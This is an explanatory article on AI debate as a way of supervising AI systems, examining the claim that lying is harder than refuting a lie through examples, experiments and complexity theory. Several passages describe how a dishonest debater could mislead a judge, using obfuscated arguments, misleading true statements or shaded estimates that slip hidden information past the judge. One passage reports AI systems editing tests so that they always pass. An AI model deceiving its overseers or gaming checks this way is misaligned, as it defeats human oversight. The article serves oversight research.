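# The Claim That Lying Is Harder Than Refuting a Lie in AI Debate

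## What the claim says and the debate game it belongs to

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems answer the same question and argue about it in turns, a person who knows less than either of them picks a winner, and the developers train both systems to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. It rests on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which researchers have argued over ever since.

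Developers need a method like this because of how they train AI systems. For a simple job, such as picking up a block with a robot arm, a person can demonstrate and the system can copy. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one, so the system can learn from people's ratings. For other tasks, people struggle even to rate the result. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of drafting contracts. A misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions, yet no developer can afford to have lawyers read an entire contract for every training example.

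Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Its supervisor would have to notice, among many other things, that the agent had calculated hundreds of subgroup statistics and built the paper around the most surprising one. As an example of the harm weak supervision can do, they note that AI systems often cheat in slightly misconfigured programming exercises by editing the tests so that they always pass, and that some systems have gone on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

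Irving and colleagues reasoned that a second AI system could help by pointing out flaws. But an alleged flaw may be mistaken, or too subtle for the person to assess, so someone has to answer the critic, someone has to answer that reply, and the continued exchange becomes a debate.

### The rules and the vacation example

The simplest version of the game has five steps.

1. Both agents see a question.
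2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

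The argument is needed only during training, so afterwards the developers can stop after step 2 and take the answer. Irving and colleagues expected human judges to be too expensive to decide every debate, so they suggested training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates.

Here, an agent is honest if it defends the answer it believes is correct, and dishonest if it defends one it believes is wrong. In the game as proposed, each agent chooses its own answer, and ideally both choose the true one. Experimenters usually assign one side to lie instead, partly because human players may be inclined to be honest.

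Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" The traveller is the judge. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the traveller cannot tell whether a better answer exists. A second agent, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, a problem the traveller had overlooked. Bob counters that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent no longer expects to change the traveller's mind and resigns. The traveller's feeling of certainty is a poor signal to stop, since he might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening and sure of Alaska one statement later.

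A great deal goes unmentioned: Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, the fact that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. That is deliberate. Each agent has to stay with one line of argument, and if Alice dropped Alaska for Hawaii on hearing about Bali she would lose, because Bali had been enough to beat Alaska. Irving and colleagues argue that when both agents are strong, the single line they choose is evidence about all the lines they left alone, so a person could follow a short debate about a question whose full justification would be far too long to read. (They back this with a theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power.)

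In an online thread about the paper, *AI Safety via Debate*, one reader asked why Alice in the example would bring up the passport at all, knowing that Bob had a strong reply. Irving called the example overly simple and suggested keeping its length of two to four statements but making the counterarguments more realistic. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to current use, in which one AI system writes a large change to a piece of software and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step to show the value is right. The reviewer picks out one step, a call to a software library, and says the library doesn't behave that way. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the version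 in production differs from the documentation. The judge can then decide the debate by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

### The claim and its three conditions

Irving and colleagues' central claim was that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They added that whether this is true "for any particular setting is empirical". If it was true, they hoped, both agents would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could at every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither agent gains by changing only its own). They also hoped that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, would find strategies close to such an equilibrium and keep them stable, and that the resulting systems would be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

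The claim combines three conditions that Irving and colleagues do not list separately. The first, existence, is that there is a short disproof, meaning a statement or brief exchange that shows the lie to be false and is small enough for the judge to check. The second, search, is that the honest debater can find the disproof with reasonable effort. The third, recognition, is that the judge accepts it.

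The passport example shows how each can fail when the others don't. Suppose Alice is lying and the passport will in fact arrive in time.

- Existence fails if the passport will arrive only because the office is about to have a quiet month. Bob is right about Bali, but no document or fact available today would prove it to the traveller.
- Search fails if the office does offer an expedited service but mentions it only in a notice that Bob would need weeks to dig out. The traveller would have believed the notice at a glance.
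- Recognition fails if Bob produces the notice and the traveller, who waited three months for his last passport, doesn't believe it.

Any one of these is enough for Alice's single sentence to win.

Irving and colleagues had seen both kinds of problem. They write that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. On search, they warn that an agent much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies the opponent cannot refute, and they propose using the same model for both sides. They also consider letting each agent read the other's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it works, which they expect would make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". An honest debater can therefore know that its opponent is lying and still be unable to disprove the lie. In the online thread, a reader asked whether a company could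 choose between two suppliers by making them debate. Another participant answered that a supplier could safely claim to make its product out of baby unicorns, since its rival knows nothing about its production process.

On recognition, they worry about *belief bias*, the human tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may never change the judge's mind. They suggest remedies including majority votes among several judges, better instructions and practice, but leave the question to experiment. Evidence on one condition does not carry over to the others. For example, if an AI critic finds every bug in a program, that does not show that a judge will believe the critic.

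### What counts as a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the Oxford English Dictionary definition of lying, which is to make a false statement with the intention to deceive. People also deceive with statements they believe to be true. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman believes there is a board meeting on Wednesday and none on Thursday. She says there is no meeting on Thursday so that her listener will conclude there is none that week.

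This is a problem for the claim, because a lie is easiest to refute when some sentence in it is false. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe running into this problem in debates between human players. A dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims that together suggested something wrong, and the honest debater had to choose one of them to dispute. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer is better given everything the two sides have just said, so that the honest debater could dispute the implication itself. They also stopped asking whether a statement is true or false, since that can be unclear (is it false that the King of France is bald?), and asked which of two answers is better.

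Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of debate in which the debaters say only true things. They made this assumption because a debater gains nothing from a falsehood if its opponent can point it out and the judge can test and punish it. But true statements can still mislead. On questions such as which restaurant to visit or which immigration policy is better, Kovařík and Carey write, "misleading arguments may allow a compelling lie to defeat the correct answer".

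Irving and colleagues clearly meant the claim to cover misleading behaviour as well as false statements, since they want judges to punish such behaviour whenever the other agent exposes it. If the claim covered only false statements, it would be easier to defend but much less useful, because a debater could defend a wrong answer to the end without making a false statement.

The claim does not cover a further kind of deception, which Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. A debater that wins with accurate statements and leads the judge to the correct verdict can still shape what the judge comes to think about some other matter, by choosing which accurate statements to make, how to frame them and in what order. In their mathematical model, the debater has to report a long series of estimates, and small errors do not make it lose. If it shades its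 estimates slightly to hint at something nobody asked about, the amount of information about it in the judge's record can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Even a proof of the 2018 claim would not rule this out, because the answer under debate is correct.

### What "harder" measures

The most direct measure of difficulty is the chance of winning. Irving and colleagues used it in their one machine experiment, in which two programs saw a handwritten digit and a third, the judge, saw only the few pixels that the first two chose to reveal. Neither could fake a pixel, but the dishonest one could pick pixels that made a 5 look like an 8. With six pixels, and with both sides naming their digit in advance, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. The same judge recognised 59.4% when shown six pixels chosen at random. Lying was harder here in the sense that it usually lost, but the win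 rate doesn't measure whether it also took more effort.

Theorists measure difficulty by computation. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized the hope that debates make it "easier to tell the truth than to lie". In their definition, the honest debater has a fixed limit on computing time and must win more often than not against an opponent with no limit. The definition does not consider how much computation the liar uses. Their 2026 guarantee is more modest. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with effort comparable to its opponent's.

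"Harder" can also refer to the effort of inventing a lie or to the number of words. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's plain-language summary of the proposal, describes staff playing a version of the game in which one of them had to lie about a hidden picture. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because it is "cognitively difficult to construct a detailed lie". This observation was about people playing informally.

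The length of a refutation matters because the game limits statements. If a one-sentence lie takes fifty pages to refute, it can't be refuted in a debate of ten short turns, however easy those pages are to write. A participant in the online thread feared that the limit would favour answers with short defences. An AI system asked for a program might then aim for small size and speed, which are easy to argue for, and neglect good design, which is harder to defend. Irving accepted that the bias exists, but thought it could also be called a "bias towards answers that we can be confident of". He cared about whether it would lead to misleading answers or only to vaguer ones, including "I don't know".

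Different works make different comparisons. Irving and colleagues compare telling a lie with refuting it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which reports on debate experiments where the debaters could quote evidence and the judge could ask questions, attributes to Irving and colleagues the hypothesis that lies are easier to refute than the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare lying with telling the truth. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, lies might be easier to attack than truths but still so hard to attack that most go unrefuted within the length of a debate.

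### Four views of the claim

Irving and colleagues expected honesty to have a built-in advantage, because a liar has to make each new statement fit the surrounding facts. Kovařík and Carey think the advantage depends on the question, especially on whether the few facts a judge has patience for can settle it. According to Barnes and Christiano, the advantage can fail when debaters have limited computing power, because a dishonest debater can then produce an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both sides know contains an error neither can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and more recently Li and colleagues, hold that the right rules can restore the advantage, at least for questions that meet certain conditions.

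Some of the same people have supported and criticized debate. Christiano co-wrote both the 2018 proposal and the account of obfuscated arguments that cast the most doubt on it, and Irving has co-written two of the attempts to fix it.

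## The case for the claim: consistency, commitment and the one-flaw rule

Irving and colleagues expected honest debaters to win mainly because a lie has to fit the facts around it. An honest debater describes something real, so its details agree with one another without any planning. A liar has to make details up, and each one it adds to defend its lie is another claim its opponent can check. Two rules of the debate game should turn this advantage into wins. A debater loses once its opponent exposes one flaw in its case. Each debater also states its answer before the argument begins, so a liar can't switch to a better lie partway through.

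### The cat-or-dog game

Irving and colleagues built a website where three people could play a simple version of the game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge doesn't. One debater argues for the right animal and the other for the wrong one. They can tell the judge anything and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel of the photograph per game, and that pixel is the only thing they can't lie about.

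In the example they give, the photograph shows a cat. Alice says so, and Bob claims it is a dog.

1. Alice draws a small, thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye.
2. Bob can't admit that, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass.
3. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle.
4. They go on until they disagree about one particular pixel and Bob can't think of a plausible reply. Alice reveals the pixel and wins.

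Bob's trouble starts at step 2. Before he mentioned grass, he had told one lie, about the animal. Now he needs the pixels above or below the "eye" to be green, and if he claims they are, he commits himself to a colour that Alice can check by showing those pixels.

A debater who can reveal only one pixel can use it as a threat. Alice can tell the judge the colour of a pixel without revealing it. If she is lying, Bob can reveal that pixel to prove it and win, so if he doesn't, the judge can take her word. The judge can learn the colours of many pixels this way without seeing any of them. Irving and colleagues concluded that the only real limits were the length of the debate and whether the judge could follow it.

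*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments on how people judge debates, gives a second example, about a photograph of a puppy. Red, the honest debater, draws a box around one of its long, floppy ears. Blue, the liar, draws a box around part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. Red replies that a pointed ear at that angle would have part of the head next to it, and marks the place, where there is only brick. Blue says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red points out that there would then be an edge where the bricks cover the animal, but the area is all one colour. Blue resigns before anyone reveals a pixel. Each of Blue's two replies answered Red's previous point but led to a new objection.

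These examples are illustrations, and the only results behind them come from informal play. Irving and colleagues reported that the honest side usually won and left formal tests to future work. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* reports the same pattern but adds that it may occur only because the players are people. For instance, a judge can give each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player reads them off the picture, while a human liar struggles to invent them that quickly. People also give themselves away by tone of voice, eye contact or pauses. An AI debater might do none of this, so a win that depends on it isn't evidence about AI debaters. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) uses models instead of people, with two debaters that see an image and a judge that doesn't.

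The consistency argument also fails if a liar prepares a consistent story. If Bob imagines a complete photograph of a dog before the game and describes that, his statements will agree with one another, just as Alice's do. The judge can then tell the two stories apart only by comparing them with outside evidence, which in this game is the pixel. In a debate where the judge can check nothing, consistency alone won't expose a well-prepared liar.

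Even when the judge can check a pixel, Bob may accept the colour of every pixel Alice names and dispute only what the pixels show together. Alice won the argument about grass because the judge already knew how grass looks. If the dispute had been about the typical markings of a rare breed, the judge might have had no basis for choosing between the two accounts.

Finally, someone has to notice the contradictions. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements with a judge who can keep only three in mind. If Bob's 80th statement contradicts his fifth, the judge won't notice unless Alice uses a turn to put the two side by side. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* reports a simpler failure, in an informal debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science. The layperson judging it misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the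 judge was thinking and never corrected the misunderstanding. The experimenters then let the judge ask questions during the next debate.

### One exposed flaw loses the debate

Irving and colleagues proposed a debate game in which a debater who gives five arguments can lose because the opponent shows that one of them is flawed, even if the opponent ignores the other four. In competitive debate, by contrast, debaters lose marks if they leave any of their opponent's arguments unanswered. Without the one-flaw rule, a liar could make more arguments than anyone could answer in a few short turns. The rule lets the honest debater attack only the weakest argument, so extra arguments just give the honest debater more to choose from.

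The rule is unnatural for judges to follow. Irving and colleagues give an example in which Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. Alice shows that the weaker point is misleading, but the judge is still tempted to believe Bob because of the other one. They suggest giving judges explicit instructions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes the instruction as an automatic vote against any debater caught in a lie, which would mean that the best debaters never lie, provided lies are easier to refute than truths. But a judge can't always settle whether a debater has lied. The rule makes a successful refutation decisive but doesn't make refutation easier, so it can't by itself establish that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

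Honest debaters make mistakes too, and they can lose by the same rule. An honest debater that makes ten statements, with a 3% chance of getting a detail wrong in each, will make at least one error in about a quarter of its debates, and a dishonest opponent needs only to find it. The liar is still worse off, because its answer is wrong and some part of its case has to be false or misleading. But if the liar's flaw is deep and the honest debater has made an obvious mistake about a date, the mistake about the date is easier to show to a judge.

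Irving and colleagues considered changes that would soften this:

- Debaters could state how confident they are in each point. An argument built from many weak clues shouldn't collapse because one of them proves unreliable, so an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. They add that people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and that it would take experiments to show that such debates work.
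- A different agent could make each statement and win or lose on that statement alone. Alice's seventh statement would then come from an agent with no reason to defend a mistake in her second. The judge would have to assess statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than picking an overall winner.
- The judge could give a score instead of a win or a loss. When only winning counts, a debater that is behind gains by gambling, and a misleading claim may be a good gamble. A score would make a gamble costly if it worsened the expected result, but the judge would have to supply more information.

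The rule would be useless if a dishonest critic could keep alleging flaws until the judge believed one. Irving and colleagues address this in an example about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, where the critic has to name the *first* mistake. If the step it names is sound, the critic loses and can't move on to another.

### The handwritten-digit experiment

Irving and colleagues tested some of this in their 2018 paper, in the experiment mentioned in the previous section. It used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. The researchers first trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels, and then froze it.

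In each game the two players took turns revealing one non-black pixel to the judge until they had revealed four or six in total. Irving and colleagues decided in advance which player would be honest, reasoning that if the honest player wins against any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play well would become honest. The players needed no training because they chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible continuations of a game and favours the moves that have turned out well. Each player tried 10,000 continuations per move and used the frozen judge to determine the outcome of each one.

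Irving and colleagues ran the game in two versions. With *precommitment*, both players named a digit at the start, and the winner was the one whose digit the judge scored higher, regardless of its scores for the other eight. They played nine games for each image, one for every wrong digit, and the liar won the image if any of the nine lies succeeded. Taking the best of nine noisy games favours the liar, so they averaged three runs of each game. Without the averaging, the honest player's result with six pixels was 87.7% instead of 88.9%. Without precommitment, the liar did not name a digit and won whenever the judge's top choice was any wrong digit.

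| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side's wins without precommitment | Honest side's wins with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

These figures average over who moves first. Moving second is an advantage, and that advantage was largest without precommitment. With four pixels and the honest player moving first, the honest side won 51.0% of the time, barely better than with random pixels.

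With six pixels, dropping precommitment raised the liar's share of wins from 11.1% to 25.6%. Precommitment helps the honest player because once the liar has named an 8, every honest pixel can go towards showing that the digit isn't an 8. If the liar has named nothing, the honest player has to rule out nine wrong digits with the same three pixels, and the liar can wait to see which wrong digit is working. Irving and colleagues read this as a small example of why short debates can work, since declaring an argument in advance reduces what the debate has to cover.

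The result also shows that the honest side's lead depends heavily on precommitment, since honesty helped much less without it. A debater who has named one of ten digits can't reinterpret that answer later. A debater arguing in words can state an answer in advance and still be vague about what it means, so such a debate might come out closer to the 74.4% result without precommitment.

The judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly evenly, but the liars won mostly by claiming an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only non-black pixels. An 8 has strokes where a 5 has gaps, so the honest player could have won by revealing a single black pixel in one of those gaps, but the rules didn't allow it.

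### What the experiment could not test

The liar could only mislead by choosing which true pixels to show. In one of the sample games, the image is a 5, and the liar reveals the curve at the bottom, which could belong to a 6. The honest player replies with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none. Irving and colleagues explained the honest player's success by saying that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly show the truth than a lie. That is plausible for digits, but it doesn't follow for a question where most of the easily available evidence supports the wrong answer.

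The players could also freely query the actual judge to see how it would respond to each possible game, which debaters in front of a person couldn't do. Irving and colleagues describe this as the limiting case of debaters that make no errors of generalisation. The experiment therefore can't show whether an honest debater would find the right evidence if it had to guess what would persuade the judge, or how hard that would be. The liar had the same access, so this didn't obviously favour either side.

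*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a later rerun of the 2018 experiment, raises the more basic question of what the opponent contributes. It divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four of them, with agents that search every possible game exactly. It also adds a comparison called *consultancy*, in which a single agent, with no opponent, names whichever digit it can best make the judge believe and shows the cells that support it.

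On MNIST, a frozen judge was right 60.6% of the time when it saw four random cells. The lone agent named the right digit 90.4% of the time, so lying mostly failed in this game even without an opponent to refute it. The first agent in a debate named the right digit about 95.3% of the time. Averaging the judge's opinion over every possible choice of four cells gave 93.5%, so debate beat random cells by about 35 points but beat the averaged judge by less than two.

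The opponent made a bigger difference on some other images. Debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points across six image sets (three collections, each in two versions). But when the experimenters trained the judges on the games, which taught them how agents select evidence, debate did not meaningfully beat consultancy on any set. Their explanation is that an opponent mainly keeps the agent from choosing the rare combinations of cells that fool an unprepared judge. The judges were small networks looking at small images, and the experimenters don't rule out that debate would do better elsewhere.

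Stating answers early stops a liar from changing its story, but the rerun also found a case where it does harm. Unlike the 2018 players, its agents could choose what to argue for. If the first agent names the right digit, the second agent does best by naming the same one. The score is the difference between the two answers, so it is then always zero, and neither agent gains by showing the judge one cell rather than another. On MNIST, judges who saw only the cells fell to about 58% accuracy, no better than with random cells, although the first agent's answer was still right between 88% and 94% of the time. The proposed fix is for the second agent to name its answer only after the judge has seen all the cells.

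### Debaters of equal strength

All these reasons assume that the honest debater can match its opponent, and Irving and colleagues explicitly require the agents to be "approximately matched in strength". Even when one model plays both sides, turn order can favour one of them. They suggest letting both speak at once, playing each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving one side a handicap, as in Go. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expresses the more limited hope that misleading the judge will still be a losing strategy for "reasonably well matched" debaters, even if the answers get worse because the debaters are poor at predicting which arguments will win.

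In the rerun with frozen judges, the experimenters varied each agent's strength separately. Strengthening the second agent, whose job was to attack, made the first agent's answers slightly more honest on nearly all the image sets, but made the judge less accurate, since half the cells it saw now came from a stronger attacker. Strengthening the first agent improved the judge's accuracy. The gap between the debaters and the judge also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises 2025 experiments on four kinds of oversight game, including debate, in which success rates fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

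Two equally strong copies of a model can both be bad at catching lies. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that might appear in training. Both agents learn to be honest and to point out flaws. With no lies left to catch, they lose the ability to catch them, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play would converge.

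Equally strong debaters still don't know what each other is thinking. Irving and colleagues expected shared activations to make deliberate lies easy to discover "if not to refute", but sharing them wouldn't help against an agent that sincerely believes a wrong answer. And the judge doesn't read activations, so even if Alice knew for certain that Bob was lying about the grass, she would still have to find the pixel.

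## Which false statements have short disproofs: counterexamples, missing witnesses and alternating challenges

Revealing one pixel can disprove some lies but not others. If Bob falsely says that every pixel in a narrow strip of the photograph is green, at least one pixel in the strip has another colour, and Alice wins by revealing it. If he falsely says that there is a green pixel somewhere in the photograph, no single pixel can prove him wrong. Alice could reveal a thousand brown pixels, and he could still say that the green one is somewhere else.

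Whether a false claim has a short disproof depends on its logical form. A claim that everything of some kind has a property is *universal*, and one exception, called a counterexample, disproves it. A claim that at least one thing of that kind has the property is *existential*, and one example, called a *witness*, proves it. No single example can disprove an existential claim, so the only direct disproof is to check every candidate.

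Many claims are universal without containing the word "every". "This program has no bugs" is a claim about every possible input. "Alaska is the best place for your vacation" means that no other destination is better, so Bob can refute it by naming a better one. Irving and colleagues point out that two statements are therefore enough to find the best destination, however many there are, as long as the traveller can rank any pair. "This program has a bug", by contrast, is an existential claim that at least one input makes the program fail.

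### Who has to produce the example

Alice can refute the claim that a photograph contains a green pixel without revealing the whole photograph. She can ask Bob which pixel he means. If he names one, she reveals it and it turns out to be brown. If he won't name one, he loses, because the debate game requires whoever claims that something exists to produce it. This is a rule of the game rather than of logic, where failing to give an example doesn't prove that none exists.

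This rule divides the work unevenly:

| Claim | Honest debater's task if the claim is true | Honest debater's task if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Every X is Y | Answer each alleged counterexample | Find a counterexample |
| Some X is Y | Find an example | Ask for an example and show that it fails |

A false "some" claim is the easiest kind for the honest debater to refute, because the liar has to give an example and the honest debater only has to show that it fails. With a false "every" claim, the liar can simply assert it, and the honest debater has to find a counterexample. The 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is therefore much more likely to hold for false "some" claims than for false "every" claims.

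The rule can also make an honest debater lose. Suppose a reviewer knows that a program crashed, and so must fail on some input, but can't work out which one. The reviewer is right that the program has a bug, but under the rule still loses to a writer who says the program is fine, unless the reviewer can persuade the judge with other evidence, such as the crash report.

A claim whose parts must all be true is a small universal claim, and one false part refutes it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li and colleagues, describes a classic form of debate in which a debater supports a claim with several sub-claims, and the claim holds only if all of them do. In *The limits of AI safety via debate*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the author imagines a time traveller who has to convince someone in 1800 that he played the video game Fortnite that morning. The author first thought this burden was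 unfair, because the traveller had to show both that such a game was possible and that he had played it, while his opponent could win by defeating either point. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the opponent has to choose one point to attack and can't go back to the other. The debate therefore follows only one part of the claim, however many parts it has.

Shah also convinced the author that refuting a lie is easier than it looks, because the refuter only has to point out flaws in it and doesn't have to present the correct answer right away. The author's example is a debate in which current physics is badly wrong and both debaters know it. The honest debater can first point out inconsistencies in the physics the judge believes and introduce the replacement later. But a refutation alone doesn't tell the judge what is true, just as showing that Bali is a bad choice doesn't show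 that Alaska is a good one.

### Alternating challenges

Many claims mix the two forms. Suppose Alice tells the organiser of a dinner that there is a restaurant in town where every guest will find a dish they can eat. There are 30 restaurants, 8 guests with various allergies and 20 dishes on each menu, which makes 4,800 combinations of restaurant, guest and dish. The debate takes three statements:

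1. Alice names a restaurant.
2. Bob names a guest.
3. Alice names a dish on that restaurant's menu.

The organiser then compares the ingredients of one dish with the allergies of one guest. If Alice's claim is true, she can name the right restaurant and then a safe dish for any guest Bob picks. If it is false, then whichever restaurant she names, some guest can't eat anything there. Bob names that guest, and any dish Alice picks will fail the organiser's check.

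Each "there is" in the claim became a move for Alice, who makes the claim, and each "every" became a move for Bob, who disputes it. The order of the moves matters. The claim that every guest can find a suitable restaurant in town is much weaker, because Bob names a guest first and Alice can pick a different restaurant for each one.

Denying a claim swaps "for every" and "there is". Suppose Alice claims that there is a restaurant where every guest can find a suitable dish. If she is wrong, then for every restaurant there is a guest for whom every dish is unsuitable. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so exactly one debater can win no matter what the other does. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a debate as a chain of alternating "for every" and "there is" moves that ends with the judge's check.

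A complete disproof of Alice's claim would name a guest for each of the 30 restaurants and show that the guest couldn't eat any of its 20 dishes. That takes 600 facts, none of which refutes the claim alone. The disproof is short in the debate because the organiser checks only one of these facts. Bob doesn't have to write out the rest, but he must be able to give the right answer whichever restaurant Alice names.

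### From P to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues used this correspondence to work out how hard a question a debate could settle, replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*. This means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the steps grow with the square of the length, for example, a question twice as long takes four times as many steps. An algorithm that takes exponential time may need twice as many steps for each extra symbol.

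Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them, and each extra statement in the debate lets the judge decide problems in the next class up.

| Statements before the verdict | Form of the claim that Alice defends | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge can check it directly | P |
| One | There is an x such that… | NP |
| Two | There is an x such that for every y… | Σ₂P |
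| A fixed number, n | n alternating "there is" and "for every" | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Alternation of any such length | PSPACE |

Without a debate, the judge can answer only the questions it can solve alone, which make up P. With one statement, Alice can give the judge a witness, meaning a solution the judge can check. For example, a host may want to seat 60 guests at three tables so that no two enemies share a table. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible seatings, too many to try, but if Alice proposes one, the host can check it by looking at each pair of enemies. Problems whose solutions are easy to check in this way make up NP. Irving and colleagues compare P to training a system on examples of correct answers, and NP to training it on ratings of its own answers.

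Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) argue that problems with checkable solutions are probably the most important ones for supervising AI. These problems include cases where a system proposes a plan and gives a long justification that people could check step by step, given enough time.

PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, even if it takes exponential time. Irving and colleagues proved that for any such problem there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer. Their proof is short because a textbook result already showed that any PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating claim. Li and colleagues trace the idea of unlimited debaters convincing a limited judge to work on alternating Turing machines, a mathematical model of computation,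 that Chandra and colleagues published in 1981.

To see why alternation can reach so far, suppose Alice claims that a computer with 100 bits of memory, started in a certain state, will eventually print "yes". The computer has at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so if it runs for longer than that it is repeating itself and will never print anything new. The judge can't follow 2¹⁰⁰ steps. So Alice states what the memory will contain at the halfway point, and Bob says which half of the run doesn't lead where she claims. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and so on. After about 100 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. In logical terms, Alice claims at each stage that there is a midpoint for which both halves are correct. (The method works only if each state determines the next, so a process with random steps needs something more.)

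The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and limits only the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that the honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps to play as the theorem requires. The theorem doesn't establish whether real models could do so, or whether a liar would gain if they couldn't. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They took it to show that, in theory, systems could be limited only by their own abilities and not by the judge's ability to supervise them.

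*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervision should centre on what a model can learn, rather than on the "tempting" conclusion that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems. A judge may be able to certify an answer that no training process would ever teach a model to find.

The theorem also doesn't show that the opponent is essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to Adi Shamir's 1992 result that a single prover with unlimited computing power, questioned by a polynomial-time judge, can also establish the answer to any PSPACE problem. But this doesn't hold in general when the answer depends on human judgements that can be consulted but not written out as a program. They show that two competing debaters can still make efficient checking possible for such questions.

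### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. A computer can quickly test whether one number is prime, but a judge who wanted an exact count over a huge range would have too many numbers to test.

The six primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice falsely says there are seven. The rules require her to split her total into a count for the lower half of the range and one for the upper half. She says there are four primes below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false because only 11 and 13 are prime. Bob challenges the upper half, and Alice has to split that count in the same way.

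| Bob's challenge | Alice's count for that range | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | Nothing left to split |

After four challenges, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and she loses.

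Alice can choose where to put the error but can't get rid of it. If her two counts don't add up to her total, the judge sees the mistake at once. If they do, at least one of them is wrong because the total is wrong, so Bob always has a wrong half to challenge. If she had said five instead of seven, she would have ended up denying that some prime is prime. If she had truthfully said six, Bob's challenges would always have led to a number she was right about.

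The judge in this debate does four additions and checks one number. Each doubling of the range adds one round, so to check the count of primes below 2³⁰ (about a billion), the judge needs 30 additions and one test instead of about a billion tests.

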